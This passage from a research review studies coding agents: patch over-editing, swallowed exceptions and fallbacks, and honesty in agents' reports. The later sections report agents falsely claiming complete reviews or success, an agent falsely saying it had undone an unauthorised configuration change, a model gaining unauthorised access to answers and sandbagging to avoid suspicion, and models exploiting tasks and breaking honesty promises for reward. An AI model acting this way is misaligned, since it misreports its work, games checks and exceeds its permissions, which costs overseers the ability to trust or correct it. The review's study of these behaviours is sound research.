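Luo and colleagues also found that systems explicitly told to make minimal changes produced patches about as large as those from systems without this instruction (209% and 191% larger than the developers' patches, respectively). Zhu and colleagues found that a similar instruction reduced over-editing in every model they tested. Their result is better evidence of the instruction's effect because they changed only the instruction, whereas the leaderboard systems also differ in their models and tools. But Zhu and colleagues tested single functions,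 and the instruction may work less well across a whole repository.

Much of the extra size is avoidable. Luo and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model to shorten finished patches. Across four systems, it cut the average excess from 242% to 4%, while the number of solved tasks stayed the same or rose in almost every setting. Some of the lines it removed were probably tests and scripts, which count toward a patch's size just as changes to the program itself do.

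### Which edits the tests need

Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, checked whether each part of a patch was necessary. They used 7,660 successful sessions from 18 models, all run in the same harness, GitHub's Copilot CLI. For each session, they replayed the recorded edits to find which step had written each block of changed lines. They then reverted one block at a time and reran the task's tests, counting the block as necessary if the tests failed without it.

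They illustrate this with a function, `parse_date`, that should return `None` for an empty string but raises an error instead. An agent's patch might contain four blocks:

| Block | Tests after removing it |
|---|---|
| Return `None` for an empty string | Fail |
| Check the input's type | Pass |
| Write a debugging message to the log | Pass |
| Rename a variable | Pass |

One block in four is needed, so the patch scores 0.25. Goel and colleagues call this score necessity precision. Their main results use only the blocks that change code, leaving out tests, documentation, configuration and formatting. They graded the developers' patches the same way.

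On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers, which is close to the result from Luo and colleagues. The ratio fell to 1.09 without test files and to 0.86 for code alone. Part of the gap arises because SWE-bench stores the developers' tests separately from their patches, so the 2.33 ratio includes the agents' tests but not the developers'.

Goel and colleagues define extra edits as all test edits plus every other block of edits that isn't needed to pass the tests. Of these, 61% were tests, 21% code, 13% documentation and 5% comments or formatting. The tests that agents added were useful, catching 68% of the 1,962 small bugs that the researchers planted in the patched code. The existing tests in the same files caught 46%, and the benchmark's own tests caught 77%.

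The average code score was 0.887 for agents and 0.864 for developers. Eleven of the 18 models scored significantly higher than developers, four showed no significant difference, and three, all versions of Gemini Flash, scored significantly lower.

On average, 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded. The share is higher when all the blocks are pooled, at about 26% for agents and 33% for developers. The averages per patch look better because many patches, including half of the developers' patches, contain only one code block, and a successful patch with one block automatically scores 1.

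Reviewers can't safely ignore the unneeded blocks. Goel and colleagues checked 3,559 of them by running short programs that called the changed code, and 89% of the blocks affected how that code behaved. For example, some raised or swallowed an exception on inputs that the tests did not cover.

Agents wrote 83% of the unneeded code blocks while constructing the fix. Only 4% came from debugging steps, although the researchers had expected much of this code to be left over from debugging. A harness that deleted temporary scripts and print statements would therefore leave most of the over-editing in place.

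When models were asked to justify every block in a finished patch and drop any they couldn't justify, they found about 36% of the unneeded code. But about a third of the code they dropped was needed under the study's stricter check, described below.

The method can misjudge whether code is needed. If a patch contains two copies of the same check, each looks unneeded because the other still works. If two blocks depend on each other, both can look needed even though the patch would work with both removed. The tasks are also public, so models may have seen the developers' patches during training, which could make the models' code more like the developers' than it would be on new tasks.

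### Why the comparison with developers reverses

Tests cover only part of what a good fix does, so a developer's block can be useful even if no test fails without it. Goel and colleagues therefore ran a stricter check on the blocks they had classified as unneeded based on the tests. They had GPT-6.1 Sol write short test programs, then ran these on the full patch, the patch without the block, and the developers' patch. They also counted a block as needed if the developers' patch behaved like the full patch rather than like the patch without the block.

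This changed the verdict for 84% of the developers' unneeded blocks tested, but only 35% of the agents'. The check favours developers because it uses their patch as the standard. Any developer block that visibly changes behaviour matches that standard automatically, whereas an agent's block has to match a patch someone else wrote.

The researchers also tried a third rule, under which any visible change in behaviour counts as needed.

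| What counts as needed | Agents | Developers | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests fail without the block | 0.887 | 0.864 | +2.3 |
| Tests fail, or the block matches the developers' behaviour | 0.925 | 0.970 | −4.5 |
| Tests fail, or the block changes behaviour at all | 0.978 | 0.970 | +0.8 |

The last rule overrates agents because it counts unwanted changes in their favor. In 45% of the agents' tested blocks, the developers' version behaved as if the block were absent. Goel and colleagues call these blocks unrequested changes. Many are probably over-edits, but some could handle a case that the developers overlooked.

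The study therefore doesn't establish whether agents or developers write more unnecessary code, but it shows that most of the difference in total patch size on SWE-bench Verified comes from tests and documentation. The uncertainty is greater for patches with at least two code blocks, where agents scored 11 points below developers under the stricter check. People could help settle this by judging individual blocks without knowing who wrote them. Goel and colleagues have prepared such a study but have not yet run it.

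### Longer tasks

The pattern was different on DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages (unrelated to Together AI's agent of the same name). These tasks mostly involve building new features, and patches had about six times as many blocks. Code made up 58% of the extra edits. Agents and developers had similar average scores using the tests alone (0.797 and 0.785).

Models that solved more of these tasks also tended to leave more unneeded code. The rank correlation between the share of tasks solved and the code score was −0.59 across 17 models, compared with −0.10 on SWE-bench Verified. Comparing models on the same tasks still gave a correlation of −0.52, so little of the pattern is explained by stronger models solving harder tasks, which might need messier patches. The pattern also appears within each of the Claude, GPT and Gemini families.

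Goel and colleagues did not test what causes this. Successful models may write code for many requirements that the task might imply. If some of that code satisfies a hidden test, training on test results would reward the habit, even though the rest of the code goes unused. This would fit Ke and colleagues' finding that training on correctness alone increased over-editing. Newer models may also have learned from examples of more elaborate solutions.

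However, agents can solve more tasks without writing this much unneeded code. Kimi K3 solved 66% of the tasks with a code score of 0.822, while Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 68% with a score of 0.730.

### What maintainers accept

In a study that Goel and colleagues cite, four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest said they would not merge roughly half of the agents' patches that passed SWE-bench's tests. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

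The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. The researchers adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. On this scale, the models' acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below their test pass rate.

Maintainers could reject a patch for not solving the problem, breaking other code or being of poor quality. Only the last reason, which covered faults such as verbose code and ignoring the project's standards, relates closely to coding conventions. Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 had fewer patches that failed the tests and more that failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality, where GPT-5 was weaker than Anthropic's models.

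The researchers do not treat the result as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt, while a developer would normally revise a patch after comments, and the researchers think better prompts could fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers also worked without the projects' usual automated checks. The researchers removed leftover debugging files and told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, both of which favoured the agents. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results may not hold for the models in the study by Goel and colleagues.

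A smaller review in 2025 did count missing tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the developers' tests. The researchers read 15 of its patches and judged that none was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, and these had the following problems:

- all four lacked adequate tests of their own
- three had missing or incorrect documentation
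- three had formatting, linting or typing problems
- two had other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code
- one did not implement the main function correctly

The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of these four patches ready to merge. One reviewed task, a function for slicing text, shows the difference in style. The developers' version did not check the types of its arguments. The agent's version started with three such checks and moved part of the work into a new helper function.

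Extra lines can be welcome when they add tests. In these reviews, missing tests were a fault in all four of the passing patches from 2025. In the study by Goel and colleagues, 81.5% of agents' patches edited a test file, which made the patches larger but may have brought them closer to what maintainers want. The rate varied widely between models. GPT-6 Astra edited tests in all 400 of its patches, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in only 45 of 367.

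### Pull requests on GitHub

Agents also submit pull requests to working projects, where maintainers decide whether to merge them. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, collected 9,799 agent pull requests that people had reviewed. Projects merged 63% of them. The researchers then read 353 rejected and 364 merged requests to learn why they were rejected or merged.

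Among the rejected requests, 35.7% showed clear signs of technical failure, such as failing tests or a reviewer's comment that the change did not work. Another 31.2% were closed for reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and the remaining 33.1% had no visible reason. This last group would include any request that a maintainer closed without comment because they disliked its style, so the rejection rate is weak evidence about conventions.

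Most merged requests (79.1%) showed no sign that a reviewer had asked for or made changes. In 15.4%, the agent revised its work after feedback or a reviewer added commits. These changes commonly dealt with missing tests, the configuration of automated checks or the project's conventions, and less often with the main function of the code.

The need for help varied greatly between agents. Reviewers took part in 29 of the 49 merged requests from GitHub Copilot but one of 167 from OpenAI Codex. Peralta and colleagues warn against treating these figures as a ranking, because the agents worked in projects with different review practices. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) similarly argues that comparisons of agents across repositories should account for differences between the repositories.

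People may also have corrected an agent's work before researchers could observe it. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), over half of the review comments on agents' work were on pull requests that developers had opened under their own accounts. Those developers may have supplied knowledge the agent lacked or discarded its bad attempts.

*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) reports that agent and human pull requests differ in their number of commits, the files they touch, and the number of lines they change. It also finds that agents vary considerably.

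*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) tracked new code in 33,596 agent and 6,618 human pull requests. When projects removed functions or other named items, the ones agents had introduced had lasted a median of three days, compared with 34 days for the ones people had introduced. Projects changed or removed 7.33% of the agents' items and 4.10% of the people's. The paper attributes this to agents' focus on narrow tasks. The early removals could mean that agents add unnecessary code, or that projects that use agents heavily rewrite all their code faster.

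### A project's own conventions

As the corpus studies suggested, an agent that has learned the average style of public code may still miss a particular project's conventions. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) cites earlier research in which agents' pull requests needed substantial revision to meet project conventions. It also cites a finding that agents added mocks, which are stand-ins for real parts of a program, in 36% of the commits that changed tests, compared with 26% for other contributors. Whether this difference breaks a convention depends on the project.

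The cause may be that agents lack information about the project. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites a study of one Python repository in which agents often missed chances to reuse existing code. An agent that has not found a project's date parser will write another one, as would a programmer new to the project.

*Reviewing Beyond the Change* tested whether reviewers point agents to code outside their change more often in larger repositories, as we would expect if agents see less of a large repository than people do. It found only weak evidence for this, and the evidence depended on the statistical method. Reviews of human pull requests also pointed outside the change more often in larger repositories.

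Projects can supply some of the missing information in instruction files such as `AGENTS.md` and `CLAUDE.md`, which agents read before they start. According to research cited in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, files written by developers slightly raised agents' success on tasks, while files written by language models slightly lowered it. Costs rose by about 20%. These results measure whether an agent solved the task, not whether it followed the instructions.

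*Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026) includes 121 coding tasks, each with tests of the requested behaviour and separate automated checks of the project's conventions, so an agent can pass the tests but fail the checks. The paper also presents a method that collects a repository's conventions in advance and gives them to the agent. Good results with this method would show that agents can follow conventions they are told about, but not that they follow them by default.

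These studies concern project rules or reviewers' judgments, and none measures idiomatic style directly. Researchers could measure it by training a simple predictive model, like those in the corpus studies, on a project's older code and testing how well it predicts the lines that agents and developers wrote for the same task. If the agents' lines were much less predictable than the developers', that would suggest the agents had ignored the local style.

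### From patches to causes

None of these observations shows whether a KL penalty preserved a habit. Together AI's DeepSWE, one of the systems compared by Luo and colleagues, was trained without a penalty, according to its published recipe. Its successful patches changed 70% more lines than the developers' patches, while the median across the systems was 122% more. The systems also differed in their harnesses and in other parts of their training, so this doesn't show that the penalty is useless.

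Patch size can be misleading. The three systems running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the same model or nearly the same one, but their patches ranged from 18% to 1,009% larger than the developers'. A KL penalty in Anthropic's training could not explain most of that difference, because it would have affected all three systems.

Goel and colleagues' code score varies less with the harness. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.911 in an editor-based harness and 0.909 in Copilot CLI on the same tasks. When every model used Copilot CLI, scores ranged from 0.765 for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 0.946 for GPT-5.6 Luna. This suggests that the amount of unneeded code depends mostly on the model, and therefore on its training.

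But fine-tuning examples or a reward for concise code could lead to the same patches. To separate these causes from the KL penalty, researchers would need to compare training runs that differ only in the KL coefficient, testing the resulting agents in the same harness on tasks published after their training data was collected.

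## Error handling and failure reports by deployed agents

The size of a patch doesn't affect whether tests pass, but a crash makes them fail. An agent can prevent a crash by hiding the error, so honest error reporting is the convention that a test-based reward is most likely to erode.

### A function that returns 0 when its query fails

Suppose an online shop needs a function that looks up how many units of an item it has in stock:

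```python
# hides the failure
def stock_count(db, item):
    try:
        row = db.fetch_one("SELECT units FROM stock WHERE item = ?", item)
        return row["units"]
    except Exception:
        return 0

# lets the failure show
def stock_count(db, item):
    row = db.fetch_one("SELECT units FROM stock WHERE item = ?", item)
    return row["units"]
```

The `except Exception` line is a broad catch, which treats almost every error the same way, including the programmer's own mistakes. If the database table is really called `inventory`, the query fails every time, and the upper version returns 0 for every item. Here is how both versions would do on four plausible tests:

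| Test | Correct query, failure hidden | Correct query, failure shown | Wrong table name, failure hidden | Wrong table name, failure shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An item with 12 units returns 12 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| A sold-out item returns 0 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| The product page loads | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| The product page loads while the database is down | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |

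The version that hides the failure passes every test that the other version passes, and up to three more. With an all-or-nothing reward, the test in the top row still catches the wrong table name. But if the suite lacks a test like that, a function that never works earns the full reward.

One extra test would change the incentive:

```python
def test_failed_query_raises():
    with pytest.raises(DatabaseError):
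        stock_count(broken_db, "lamp")
```

This test passes only if the error reaches the caller. A programmer could pass the whole suite by letting `stock_count` raise its error, then catching it in the product page and displaying "stock unknown".

Tests often leave failure paths unchecked. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) measured how many of the lines added by agents were covered by tests. In Java, tests missed only 13% of the `if` statements but 86% of the lines in exception-handling blocks, though there were just 43 of those lines. In Python, tests missed 81% of the 1,356 exception-handling lines, but they also covered most other kinds of line poorly. These tests come from working projects, not training environments, but developers who build training tasks from similar projects would probably inherit the gap.

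The hidden failure then causes mistakes in the code that calls the function. A reordering program that receives 0 will buy more lamps even if the warehouse is full of them, because the function returns 0 both when an item is sold out and when the database is down. Logging the error helps a person who reads the log, but the reordering program still receives 0.

Agents are easy to mislead in the same way. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested three GPT-5.6 models with APIs, the interfaces programs use to request data from each other. When an API failed silently, the models reported a wrong count in 59.0% to 89.4% of runs. Telling them to check the data themselves cut this rate to about 4.5%, but their accuracy with working APIs fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because they mostly refused to answer.

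### What programmers report

Karpathy (2025), an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, wrote on X in October that language models were "mortally terrified of exceptions", even unlikely ones. He said he didn't know what labs were doing to the models during reinforcement learning, and jokingly asked for better rewards when exceptions occur. One programmer replied that recent models even replace unexpected values with fake ones so that a function can never fail. Another thought Claude Sonnet 4.5 had improved on the "bonanza of swallowed exceptions" in earlier versions.

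In *AI coding agents rely too much on fallbacks*, Goedecke describes asking OpenAI's Codex to group the pages of a wiki by topic. The Louvain method, which finds clusters in a network, is suitable for this. He writes that agents given such a task usually add a simpler fallback, such as grouping pages alphabetically, in case the method fails. A programmer who looks only at the output may not know which of the two produced it. He thinks this does the most harm when people are trying out new ideas, because they rarely read prototype code line by line and may judge an idea by the fallback's results.

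Researchers at Columbia University's DAPLab built more than 15 applications with five coding tools and sorted hundreds of failures into nine patterns, one of which was error handling. In a journal app, the request for an AI-written summary failed, and the code recorded the error in a developer console that most users never open. The user saw only a "Generating…" message that never changed. In another case, the agent had used a placeholder key instead of asking for a real one, so the request failed and the app displayed a stock sentence about having had a good day. The team, which finished testing in November 2025, gives no rates, so its catalogue shows that the problem occurs in several tools but not how common it is.

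Karpathy and Goedecke both suspect that reinforcement learning is the cause, but neither offers evidence about training. Goedecke calls it his "best guess", reasoning that code with fallbacks is more likely to succeed. The stock example shows only how this could happen. These accounts also come from people who noticed a problem, and people rarely write posts about agents that handle exceptions sensibly.

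### Counting broad catches and fallbacks

The largest count comes from *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), which ran code-checking tools on files before and after each of 302,579 commits by five coding assistants. Broad exception handling was the most common problem the assistants introduced, with 41,374 cases, or 14.9% of all the problems in Python code. In one case, Claude Code wrote code that loaded a settings-like data file and followed it with `except: pass`, which silently discards any error. Someone fixed it within hours.

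The tools flag a broad catch whether or not the code then reports the error, so 41,374 is not a count of swallowed exceptions. About 91% of the commits introduced no problem of any kind. The main results also don't compare agents' commits with human ones, so they can't show that agents introduce these problems more often than people.

Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, built a scanner for code that conceals failures and ran it on 955 files attributed to AI and 955 human files of similar size in the same languages.

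| Kind of problem | AI files | Human files |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions swallowed or neutralised | 263 | 185 |
| Scattered fallbacks | 33 | 35 |
| Return values that confuse absence with failure | 30 | 32 |
| Background tasks without supervision | 80 | 96 |

The AI files had 42% more exception-handling failures, which supports the complaint about exceptions. Fallbacks, the subject of Goedecke's complaint, were about equally common in both groups. Parris designed the scanner to find a pattern he already expected. He also matched files only by language and size, so the groups may differ in what their programs do. But the other three rows show that the scanner did not just flag more of everything in AI code.

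A count of defensive code can't show whether the code was needed. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *ParanoiaEval* with 200 pairs of tasks, where the two tasks in each pair differed in one fact. For example, the repository in one task might show that calls run one at a time, so they can't collide. The other task would lack that fact, which makes a guard against collisions more reasonable. The researchers ran eight models in Claude Code and Codex.

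In a quarter of the pairs, the fact rules out a failure. Agents took precautions against that failure in 39.2% of runs without the fact and 30.2% of runs with it. With the fact, the rate ranged from 12.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 48.7% for Claude Opus 5. These figures do not measure hidden errors, because the precautions include checks that fail visibly and extra verification as well as fallbacks.

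The benchmark also had tasks where someone else was responsible for a risk, where the user had set a limit on checking, or where the user had accepted the risk. Across all four kinds, 92.7% of the runs with an unnecessary precaution still passed the task's tests, so a reward based on those tests would rarely discourage such precautions.

### Evidence of too few checks

Other studies find that models write too little defensive code. Li and colleagues found that small models' Java methods were often less robust than human ones. More than 90% of the shortcomings were missing conditions, and 70% of these omissions were in the first line of the method, a natural place to check inputs. The proportion of less robust methods fell from 45.8% for the smaller Qwen model to 33.9% for the larger one, so this result may not extend to frontier models.

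*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* reports a similar result on a much larger scale. Across 787,562 pairs of functions, model-written code had roughly half the lines and half the branching of human code, which left less room for checks. However, the models wrote each function from its description alone, while the human versions had often grown over years of use, and programmers add many checks only after something goes wrong.

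The difference may also be smaller in practice. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) compared human code with code that was probably AI-generated on more than 50 measures, and found much smaller differences than earlier studies had. The paper suggests that developers use AI carefully in real projects. If so, they may remove some needless guards before researchers measure the code.

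These findings don't necessarily conflict with the complaint, because an agent can add checks for failures that can't happen and still miss real ones. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) tested 11 models on tasks from 35 open-source projects. On average, they solved 60.7% of the tasks but handled only 14.8% of the defects that the task description did not mention. Neither kind of study establishes how often agents swallow exceptions. Measuring that would require checking what each handler does with the error.

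### Competing explanations

Besides reinforcement learning on tests, another possible cause is training on people's preferences. Parris suggests that raters punish a crash more than a wrong or degraded answer, so models learn to avoid visible failure. Code with many guards may also look thorough to someone who reads it quickly.

In the only relevant set of ratings, developers preferred runs without unnecessary precautions. Luo, Zhang and colleagues asked 20 experienced developers to rate successful runs without telling them which model had produced each one. For tasks where the failure couldn't happen, runs with unnecessary precautions scored 2.72 out of 5, and runs without them scored 3.82. The developers would have accepted 45% of the runs with these precautions as they were, and 78% of the runs without them. Still, hired raters who see a short snippet and never maintain the code might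 prefer the version with precautions.

The habit could also come from pretraining. Human code contains swallowed exceptions too, as the 185 failures in Parris's human files show, and a model may have learned broad catches from tutorials written so that every example runs. But many tutorials leave out error handling to keep the code short, which could teach the opposite. The small models that Li and colleagues tested used exception handlers about as rarely as people did, which counts against pretraining as a full explanation.

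The most charitable explanation for excessive checking is that the request was vague. An agent that doesn't know whether a settings file is optional might reasonably add a fallback. But in *ParanoiaEval*, precautions against impossible failures fell by only about a quarter when the missing fact was available. Agents may fail to notice a fact in the repository, or may notice it and add the guard anyway. Stating in the request how much checking to do worked far better, reducing the share of runs with excessive checking from 78.5% to 26.4%.

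Each explanation makes a different prediction about when hidden failures should become common:

| Cause | When hidden failures become common | What should reduce them |
|---|---|---|
| Human code, including tutorials | Before any post-training | Different pretraining data |
| Raters' preferences | During preference training | Showing raters what happens when the code fails |
| Test rewards | During reinforcement learning on tests | Tests that require an error to reach the caller |
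| Vague requests | At no particular stage | Saying which failures can happen |

To test these predictions, researchers could count swallowed exceptions at each stage of training, as part of the comparison of base and post-trained models described earlier. Parris proposes part of this, comparing a base model with one trained on human feedback. Isolating the effect of the test reward would require two reinforcement learning runs from the same starting model, identical except that one includes tests like `test_failed_query_raises`. If swallowed exceptions became common only in the run without those tests, the reward would be the cause.

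Repeating both runs with several KL coefficients would show whether the penalty helps. The coefficient of 0.001 used in the training experiments on edit size would probably be too weak, because even a small gain in the pass rate outweighs the penalty.

There is some evidence that reinforcement learning makes coding style depend on the grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One set described a grader that preferred a certain style and users who preferred the opposite, and the other set reversed these preferences. If a model changes its style to match the grader in both cases, its behaviour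 depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

One of the three style choices was whether code should catch an exception and return a fallback or fail immediately. Averaged over the three choices and 14 coding evaluations, the models' tendency to follow the grader grew over the training run, while their responses to conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. So a model trained this way might write more fallbacks if it learned that graders reward them. The average doesn't show how error handling alone changed, and the experiment didn't test whether OpenAI's real graders score fallbacks higher.

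### What agents tell users

Tests don't check the agent's closing message, so a KL penalty should preserve a habit of honest reporting if the reference model has one. But finished commits rarely record partial failure, so the model may have learned little of this habit in pretraining.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) compared what agents said with what they had done. The researchers asked 12 models to review collections of files, such as the code of a payments service or a set of mathematical proofs, and to report the scope of their review. All the files fitted into each model's context. The researchers counted a file as read if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool results.

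In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent did not read every file. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed that the review was complete. It did not mention the gap in 27.5% and admitted it in 19.6%. The next table shows results for five of the models, with 100 runs each.

| Model | Read every file | Admitted the gap | Left the gap unmentioned | Falsely claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
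| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects the researchers had planted about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file. Skipping a file can still be sensible, and a good reviewer might find the important problems with a few searches.

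The record of which files an agent read comes directly from its tool calls, so it involves little judgment. A language model judged whether each report was misleading, which leaves more room for error. The tasks were also reviews, and a reviewer lacks the test feedback that an agent gets when it writes code.

Agents often make false claims of success in other settings too. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) used AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, and checked each claim of success against the apps' databases. Agents that explicitly signal when they have finished falsely claimed success in 75.8% of their failures. The rate was higher on easier tasks, because agents declared success after very little exploration.

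The same paper reports that these claims mislead language models acting as judges, because the models treat confident language as a sign of completion. If a developer uses a judge that reads the closing message to assign reward during training, a false claim could earn more reward than an honest admission.

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) catalogues incidents from real use. In one, an agent repeatedly told its user that it had reversed an unauthorised configuration change when it had not. Such incidents show how much harm a single false report can do, but not how often agents make one. Smyth and colleagues cite a study of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour. The percentage of all sessions that contained an inaccurate self-report could be much lower.

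AI companies now look for this behaviour in their own models. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores its Claude 5 models for "false completion claims" in their system cards (the safety reports released with the models). Anthropic also acknowledges in the cards that Opus 5 can pass on claims from its subagents (helper agents it delegates work to) without checking them. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic.

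Some cases involve concealment as well as carelessness. Højmark and colleagues describe an episode from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty in the o3 training run. In a coding task, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest and could finish the task only by breaking that promise. They again used invented documents, this time to change whether the model believed the grader rewarded honesty or task completion.

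| Version of the model | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

Late in training, the model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed would earn reward. This is more direct evidence of a link to reinforcement learning than there is for swallowed exceptions, although it comes from one training run and a single task. Safety training might also have changed the result. A model like this could report its failures honestly where it expected a grader to check, but not elsewhere.

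Shortcuts also make an agent's abilities harder to measure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and caught the model exploiting its tasks to learn about hidden tests. Højmark and colleagues report that METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. If evaluators count such runs as successes, they credit the model with work it did not do, but if they count them as failures, they assume it could not have solved the tasks honestly. With enough cheating, the choice of scoring rule can affect the result more than the model's ability does.
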